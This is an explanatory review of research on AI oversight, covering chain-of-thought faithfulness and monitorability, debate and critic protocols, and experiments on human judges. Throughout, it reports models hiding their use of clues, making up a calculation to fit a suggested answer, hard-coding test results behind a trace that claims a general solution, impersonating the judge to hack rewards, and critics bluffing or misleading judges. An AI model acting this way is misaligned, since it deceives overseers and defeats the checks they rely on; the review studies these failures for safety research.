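- **Insert a mistake.** The researcher changes the third step to 2 + 3 = 6. If the model now answers 6, the written sum affects its answer. If it answers 5, it either ignored the step or noticed the mistake and corrected it.
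- **Reword it.** The researcher replaces "add up the quantities" with "find the total number of units". If only the meaning of the trace matters, the answer should stay the same. If the answer changes, the model was sensitive to the wording, or the new wording changed the meaning.

If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning trace is cut short, it can reach that answer without the missing steps, but it may still have used them in the original run. Similarly, someone who adds 2 and 3 on paper may have used the paper even though they could have done the sum in their head.

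A capable model may give the same answer with or without written reasoning because it can solve the problem without it. A measure that treats an unchanged answer as unfaithfulness will score that model as less faithful, which distorts comparisons between models. Bentham and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, corrected one such measure for models' preference for certain answer options. The corrected measure closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74), so they doubted that it measured faithfulness.

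### Settling on an answer early

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut each trace at eleven points, from the very beginning to the end. At each point they made the model answer immediately, several times, and recorded how often it gave the same answer as it did after the full trace. Here is a made-up example with six points instead of eleven:

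| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A: agreement with final answer | 20% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Trace B: agreement with final answer | 98% | 92% | 96% | 90% | 94% | 100% |

As the reasoning in trace A proceeds, the model becomes more likely to give its final answer. In trace B, the model had nearly settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning, which Gai and colleagues call *premature confidence*. They measure it with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the likelihood of the final answer rises at every point and close to 0 if it has no trend. Scores below 0.4 count as premature. Trace A scores 1 and trace B scores 0.14.

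The score depends on the order of the figures, not their level. A trace whose agreement rose from 90% to 100% in steps of two points would also score 1, although the model was nearly certain from the start. An alternative measure that accounts for level sorted more than 87% of the traces into the same groups.

The researchers then had another model, o3-mini, look for logical flaws in traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, both with 32 billion parameters. The table gives the average number of flaws per trace.

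| Questions | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Traces with premature confidence had more flaws on all four tests, but the difference was large only for common sense and about 10% for science and multi-step reasoning. Wrong answers do not fully explain the difference, because even among correct answers to the common-sense questions, o3-mini found flaws in 12.5% of the traces with premature confidence and 3.7% of the others, using a slightly higher cut-off.

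The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, as one would expect if the model had fixed the answer in advance. But the paper's main example of this is doubtful. The task is to pick the idea that a man called James would *not* like. According to the trace, James would probably favour option D, "control model", and the model answers A, "manual". Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but if James likes D, that is a reason to reject it. If o3-mini often misread traces in this way, the flaw counts would be too high. DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers tried as a second auditor, also found more flaws in the traces with premature confidence. The two auditors agreed in 83.8% of the common-sense cases on whether a trace had any flaw.

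A model can reasonably commit to an answer before explaining it, as it should when asked for the capital of France. But the explanation is then weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, so a reviewer has to check whether the steps themselves support the answer.

The same is true of an explanation that a model writes only because someone asked for one. Gai and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 936 from 467, 55 and 524 (467 + 524 − 55 = 936). During training, some versions of the model stopped writing steps and gave only the final equation. When the researchers told one of these versions to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, and its written reasoning contained 169 flaws. A version that normally wrote out its steps solved 98, with two flaws in its reasoning.

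### When a model needs the trace

Most hints in these experiments are very easy to use. A model can read "the answer is A" and choose A without writing anything, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in its trace. Longer reasoning is different because a model produces text one small piece at a time and can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before each piece. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that a long enough chain of such steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory.

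*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) tested this by making the hints harder. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used mathematics questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The answers were whole numbers, so a model could not guess from a short list. The 131 hints ranged from simple to complicated. One was an email containing a puzzle about a donkey that eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8. According to the email, the target answer is the solution to the puzzle plus 4, so the model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and then that the answer is 15.

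METR looked for traces that neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out. It found three possible cases among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning.

This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which required the trace to acknowledge the hint. In METR's made-up example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts such a trace as informative because a reader can follow the calculation, even though the story about the dream is false.

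METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. The reader, OpenAI's o3, saw the question, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and passed 96.2% of those that did not. Even when the models could use the clue without writing anything, o3 flagged about 99% of the runs that used it. This probably worked because the questions were so hard. A trace that reaches the right answer without a working derivation looks suspicious, even if it doesn't mention a clue.

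If only 1% of runs used a hidden clue, about four in five flags would still be false alarms. The test conditions also favoured detection, because METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues and left out clues they did not use reliably. In ordinary work, a model may reach a good answer partly from a clue and partly from evidence, and a reader may find a respectable argument for it.

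Two other findings seem to contradict METR's. Anthropic's models were less likely to mention hints on harder questions, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that traces were consistently less informative on harder tasks. But METR varied the difficulty of the clue, while Anthropic compared easier and harder questions. When a hard question comes with an easy hint, a model can gain a lot from the hint without needing to write about it. A reviewer should therefore ask how hard the suspected shortcut would be to take. A model can adopt a manager's opinion without writing out any steps, but it probably needs them to combine figures from five tables.

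Newer models solve harder problems without visible reasoning, so fewer tasks require written steps, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

### Looking inside the model

Hint experiments and altered traces provide indirect evidence, because they compare a model's answers under different conditions. Interpretability research examines the computation itself. Anthropic's researchers used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. They built a copy of the model and replaced part of its network with simpler components, many of which were active only for a recognisable pattern, such as a number ending in 9. They then drew a graph of which components influenced which others in producing the answer. To test the graph, they suppressed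 or activated components in the original model and checked whether its output changed as expected.

In a more troubling case, the researchers asked the model for a result that depended on the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out, and told it the answer they had got. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer and made up a cosine to fit. Checking the answer would have shown it was wrong, and redoing the calculation would have exposed the wrong cosine, but only the graph showed where the cosine came from.

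This is evidence about a single run, which the hint experiments cannot provide. But the researchers needed hours to interpret the graph for even a short prompt, and the graph captured only part of the computation. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models do not have.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) tries to automate part of the work. It builds a similar graph for each step of a trace and trains a classifier to tell correct steps from incorrect ones by their graphs. The structure of the graphs strongly predicted errors. In some cases, the researchers used the analysis to find a component involved in a mistake and corrected the model's reasoning by adjusting that component. This suggests that the patterns are connected to the causes of errors.

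The patterns differed greatly between kinds of task, so a classifier trained on arithmetic, for example, may be of little use for logic. The method estimates whether a step is correct, while circuit tracing was used in the study of addition to check whether the model's explanation matched its computation. The school explanation of 36 + 59 would pass a test of correctness even though the model computed the sum another way.

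### Training models to write more informative traces

Better training might make traces more faithful. Anthropic tried rewarding Claude for right answers to hard mathematics and coding problems, on the theory that a model that relies more on its written reasoning will also disclose more. The share of traces that mentioned hints rose at first, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. Rewarding right answers does not directly reward explaining how the model reached them.

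Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward the trace for being informative about the output. For each question, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. The researchers then compare how likely an output is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after all the traces in the group. For an output one word long, the reward is

log (probability after its own trace ÷ average probability after every trace).

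Suppose there are four traces. One output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, so the average is 0.3. The ratio of 0.9 to 0.3 is 3, and the reward is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If the output is equally likely after all four traces, the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0, because a reader who has seen the question can't predict the output any better by also reading the trace. For longer outputs, the researchers divide by the length.

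The training concentrates on the least informative traces, so the model gains little by improving traces that are already clear. A penalty also discourages changes in the output that follows a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving phrases new meanings that a reader would not know.

Some of the clearest results come from a coding model whose earlier training had left its reasoning traces uninformative. It often wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but failed others. Sometimes it hard-coded the expected results while its trace described a general solution. An AI monitor tried to identify the programs that failed the other tests from the traces alone.

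| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that passed all the tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Bad programs that the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other programs that the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

After training, the traces more often described what the programs really did. Rewarding length alone did not achieve this. It produced traces of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the bad programs. Much of the improvement came from the model writing better programs, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining bad ones.

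There is weaker evidence that the trained traces have more influence on the answer. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that measurably changed the probability of the final answer. They used graduate-level science questions and a model already trained to write short traces. The share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, but the margins of error overlap widely. On questions about harmful requests, the traces became more consistent with the answers, but their measured influence did not increase.

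The reward is also limited for analytical work because a trace can predict an output very well without giving the reason for it. For example, "I will count all orders" makes the 8% return rate almost certain but leaves out the manager's remark that may have prompted the choice.

Gai and colleagues train models not to commit to an answer early. Their method truncates reasoning traces during training and rewards those in which the model's confidence in the correct answer builds gradually. On hard Countdown puzzles, accuracy more than tripled, rising by 42 percentage points, and the rate of flawed reasoning fell by 48 percentage points. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

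A more direct solution is to compute the answer from the trace. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its reasoning as a graph of operations, and a program executes the graph to get the answer. For the November returns, the program would filter the orders, add the quantities and output 5. We would know that the written addition produced the 5 because the program executed it.

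An AI that analyses data by writing code already offers much the same assurance. But neither the code behind the packaging analysis nor a graph of operations would show why the AI chose to count the recent orders. Finding out whether the manager's remark affected that choice requires deleting the remark and rerunning the analysis, preferably many times.

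## How does adversarial challenge work, and when should the better argument win?

In an adversarial challenge, an opponent looks for the step where an argument fails, so that a judge can check that step instead of the whole argument. The better argument should win if the opponent can find the faulty step and the judge can recognise the fault. Challenges often helped AI judges in experiments, but opponents trained to win also learned to mislead them.

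### Critics, cross-examination and debate

The packaging analysis, in which an AI counted 60 recent orders that customers could still return, can illustrate the main forms of challenge.

A critic reads the analysis and writes down the flaws it finds, such as the effect of those 60 orders. The judge then reads both the analysis and the criticism.

In cross-examination, a challenger goes through the steps in order and accepts or disputes each one. It might accept the figures for the old packaging but dispute the choice of orders for the new packaging. The judge rules only on the disputed step.

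In a debate, two AIs argue opposing sides and answer each other. If one claims that customers usually return products within a week, the other might produce return dates that contradict this. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer unopposed.

### How one step can decide an argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

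The claim is plausible because an argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false step. An opponent can point to that step, demand the reasons for it, and challenge those reasons in the same way until the dispute is about something the judge can check.

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, a proposer claims there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, the proposer splits the disputed range in half and states how many primes each half contains. The challenger then names the half with the false count.

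| Round | Disputed claim | Proposer's split | Challenger disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, and 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, and 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now only needs to test the number 15, which is 3 × 5. The judge also checks that each split adds up, as in 4 + 3 = 7, because otherwise the proposer could support a false total with true parts. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over a million numbers takes about 20 rounds.

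A proposer with the right total can still lose by supporting it badly. Suppose the proposer correctly answers 6, but claims that there are 5 primes from 1 to 8 and 1 from 9 to 16. Both counts are false, and the challenger can pursue either one. A successful challenge therefore shows that the argument is unsound, but the conclusion may still be true.

Debates about practical questions can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate between two AIs over a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the result by tracing the function's steps. The critic disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the version in use differs from the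 documentation. A judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

To study how far this can go, Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program *H* that can perform only quick checks. If each side makes one statement, the proposer can win on a question *q* when there is a statement *x* that no reply *y* can defeat:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Longer debates add further statements and replies to the formula. If a single AI proposes answers and nobody replies, the judge can handle only questions whose answers it can check quickly. If there is a debate and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

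Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which an image classifier judged handwritten digits from only six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate version, two programs saw the whole image, argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels to the classifier. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the opponent didn't. Committing to an answer makes lying harder because the liar can't switch answers in response to the evidence. This was an easy setting for honesty, though, because neither program could lie about a pixel.

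### What the debaters and the judge must be able to do

The PSPACE result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A real debater may miss the flaw in a dishonest opponent's argument, especially if that opponent is much more capable. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model on both sides to keep them evenly matched, but two copies may overlook the same errors.

The judge must decide the final step correctly and recognise when a set of smaller claims fails to support the larger one. A judge who already believes a false claim may reject a good objection to it. Irving and colleagues regard it as an open question whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

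Refuting one step is also less decisive when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. If a manager calls a supplier unreliable because of five late deliveries, showing that one arrived on time still leaves four late ones. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater was too confident in it.

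Debaters can influence what a judge believes about other questions even when the verdict is correct. Suppose the question is whether new packaging reduced returns. A debater could correctly argue that it did not, but take every example from the same supplier, leaving the judge with a poor opinion of that supplier. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this problem in a mathematical model of cross-examination. In the model, a debater can slant each step slightly without losing, and the information this conveys about an unrelated question can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

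### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An *obfuscated argument* is a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example about prime numbers. In a small version, a dishonest proposer claims that 10,403, which is 101 × 103, is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 25, from 26 to 50, from 51 to 75 or from 76 to 101. These ranges are enough because a number that isn't prime must have a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 102. The challenger finds the factor 101 and disputes the last range.

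If the number is instead the product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long, the challenger can't tell which range to dispute. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the ranges contains a factor, but there is no known fast way to find it. The challenger could guess, but if the proposer makes ten subclaims in each of three rounds and only one path leads to the flaw, random guesses will follow that path in only one of every 1,000 debates on average.

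In this case the challenger could explain the quick test to the judge. In other subjects, even an honest argument may be long and complicated, and a dishonest opponent can insist that it must contain an error somewhere. The judge then hears the same objection whether the argument is good or bad. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

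One remedy is a form of cross-examination, described by Holland and colleagues, in which the proposer must write out the complete argument. The challenger follows every step, and the judge still checks only the disputed one. But the proposer can no longer expand only the parts in dispute. In the software debate, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### The prover-estimator protocol

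Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, which lets an opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. A *prover* splits a claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then challenges the estimate for one subclaim as too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains only if it correctly says whether an estimate is too high or too low, and it gains more the further off the estimate is. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimate with the person's judgement. In earlier rounds, it compares the estimate for a claim with the estimates for its subclaims, so the estimator takes a risk if its estimates contradict each other.

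Suppose that exactly one of ten subclaims is false and that neither side knows which. The estimator can say that one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the prover's argument depends on all ten being true, and the chance of that is zero. Whichever subclaim the prover contests is probably true, in which case the estimate of 90% is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error falls to at most one point, so the prover gains very little by obfuscating.

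Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, an estimator can withstand a dishonest prover in this way without vastly more computing power. The computation required rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, so each round has to split a claim into only a few.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't create a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a small number.

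Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning that majority would require errors in a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim that most studies support the drug has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100, so even if each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the proof could be certain to contain an error.

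The protocol can therefore reject a correct but delicate proof along with the obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for less exact claims. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 version fixes the error. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many debates, so the judge can still get a particular debate wrong.

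In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on questions about long texts. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave the judge no useful information, instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that training may fail to find an honest strategy even when the rules favour one. But both players started from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and more capable models might do better.

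### Training a solver against a critic

When an AI judge supplies the reward for training another model, that model may learn to get high scores from the judge instead of solving the problem, which is a form of *reward hacking*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The model acted as both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which tried to show that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and voted eight times on whether the solver should win. The solver's reward, *r*, was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. If the solver won six of the eight votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

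The judge stayed the same throughout training. It could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon passed it. For comparison, the researchers also trained one solver without a critic and another rewarded using the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% |
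| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between training with a judge and training with true answers. That is an improvement of only two percentage points, measured over three training runs without a critic and four with one. The critic's effect later in training matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while the judge's approval kept rising. A developer who doesn't know the true answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training then.

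The judge's reliability also decayed steadily without a critic but held up for much longer with one. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and about 0 when verdicts are no better than chance. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

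Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It received no reward for conceding. Some of its objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers restored the balance by imposing limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. Even at 150 words, the critic sometimes gained an advantage by using bold type and emphatic language. A tight limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

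Letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was weak but made no difference with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. The solver's reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique.

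A critic that can recognize the correct answer may also fail to convince the judge of it. In a separate test with known answers, a critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do this well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict.

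The judge in these experiments had to rule on the solver's final answer, not on its reasoning. A solution that reached the right answer through a faulty step was supposed to win, so the 74.7% doesn't measure how many solutions were sound. This rule also removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. In the debate about primes, the judge can stop after finding that 15 isn't prime. A judge who has to rule on the final answer must still work out whether it is right despite the faulty step, which may mean solving the whole problem.

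### Critics who learn to mislead

Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with a similar one by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker judge assessed the solutions. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to criticise solutions harshly whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the solver was allowed a rebuttal, the critic learned to approve the solution at first and condemn it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

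Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems before training, and that Wells and colleagues had restricted the length of its reasoning. These differences may partly explain the contrast. But Kenton's critics also overwhelmed the judge until the researchers limited how much the critics could write. Both experiments therefore suggest that a critic rewarded only for winning will exploit the judge's weaknesses if the rules allow it.

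In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver improved while the judge's verdicts got worse. This may be acceptable to a developer who wants a better solver and will discard the critic after training, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the verdict to decide whether an analysis is right.

### When an untrained critic helps

Most people who check an AI's work use existing models and don't train their own critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate under these conditions on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One AI proposed a solution, a critic could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker judge then decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

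The table shows how debate changed the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
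| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had little to gain from the critic's opinion. These judges also checked less when given a critique, and tended to summarise it instead of testing it.

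Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more correct ones. The critic often gave the judge something concrete to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. The size of the benefit depended partly on the prompt, and a simpler one reduced the larger Qwen pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Five pairs are too few to establish why debate helped some and not others. The critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking appeared together, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), instead describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Like Kenton and colleagues, the researchers scored verdicts on whether the solution was correct, so neither study measures how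 well debate exposes bad reasoning behind a right answer.

In the pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the opening statements. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure with one answer, one independent critique and one judgement. Before relying on it, a team can use cases with known answers to test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

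## Do people judge better after hearing the case against a conclusion?

People judge better after hearing both sides than after hearing one AI adviser that is wrong half the time. In one recent experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two AIs, but did not rise after a single AI argued for one answer. The advantage is much less clear when the AI is usually right. In a test with a model that was right 75% of the time, people who read arguments for both sides did no better overall than if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

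### Debate compared with a one-sided adviser

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and collected judgments from 507 non-experts. Each person first chose between two general statements about a development, then between two specific ones. About half of them held the false general belief, which made the false specific statement seem more plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

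One group then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two specific statements over three rounds. In the supersonic debate, the AI defending the true statement pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Another group questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned it, true or false. Everyone then chose again.

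Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A person can misjudge that claim even while believing that masks work. The judges were 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. They could question the AIs, which were both GPT-4o and had reference sources to cite.

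| Study | Procedure | Judgments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

After the debate, 53 of the 92 people were right (the 57.6% in the first row), which is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The changes in people's answers are better evidence that the debate helped. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, people switched about equally often whether they had started out wrong (41%) or right (44%).

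Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale after consultancy, and from 58 to 68 after debate.

In the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainstream judges more clearly than sceptics. Mainstream judges were right 71.1% of the time after debate and 56.0% after consultancy. Sceptics were right 69.0% and 64.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the mainstream judges' gain from debate came from keeping answers that were already right. They abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

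Carro and colleagues also tested whether beliefs changed more broadly by asking 89 people about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after. They take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result was not statistically significant, and the margin of error for the 58.4% figure runs from 49% to 67%.

### When the AI is usually right

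The consultants in these studies were wrong about half the time because the researchers assigned their positions. This makes the comparison with debate fair, since one of the two debaters is always wrong. But few people would keep using an AI that was wrong about half the time, and the result changes when the adviser is right more often.

The figures from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate by how much. After a session with a consultant who argued for the truth, judges were right 84% of the time. After a session with one who argued for a falsehood, they were right 37% of the time. If people responded in the same way to a consultant who was right in three quarters of sessions, their accuracy would be

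0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%.

That is slightly higher than the 70.1% they reached after debate. Judges would be equally accurate under the two procedures if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. A judge who accepted everything said by the consultant who is right 75% of the time would also be right 75% of the time, which is better than under either procedure.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments under these conditions. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was right exactly 75% of the time, but told participants only that it was right most of the time. The two-choice questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that few people know.

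In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. They made a guess, talked to an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and gave a final answer. Before the conversation, half of them also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of points to research. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list suggested looking up the exact meaning of the word *klaku*, "to cry".

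| Experiment | Help from the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | Conversation | 69% |
| First | Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 73% |
| Second | Answer and explanation | 74% |
| Second | Answer, explanation and points to research | 73% |
| Either | Accept every AI answer | 75% |

None of the groups did better than someone who accepted every answer. In the first experiment, the participants as a whole did significantly worse, at 71%. The four-point difference between its two groups was not statistically significant.

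Reading the arguments for both sides did help people on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs a separate test. It is plausible, though, because people who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. These questions made up only a quarter of the total, so even a gain of 16 percentage points on them would raise overall accuracy by just four points. That could still be worthwhile if avoiding a wrong answer matters much more than the time spent reading.

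People who caught the model's mistakes often did so by questioning it. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 40 of them, the person had drawn contradictory statements from the model, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. A model whose wrong statements were consistent with each other would be harder to catch by looking for contradictions.

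### How checking can strengthen a wrong belief

In the second experiment, online research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that received a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An AI's explanation of a wrong answer can include several true claims. A person who confirms some of them may become more confident in the answer, even though it depends on a different claim.

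The lists of research points were supposed to direct people to the weak parts of an answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points were likely to help a non-expert. Among the first 67 people to finish, those who received the lists did slightly worse (72%) than those who didn't (74%). The disadvantage disappeared in the later group, which had clearer instructions and the bonus.

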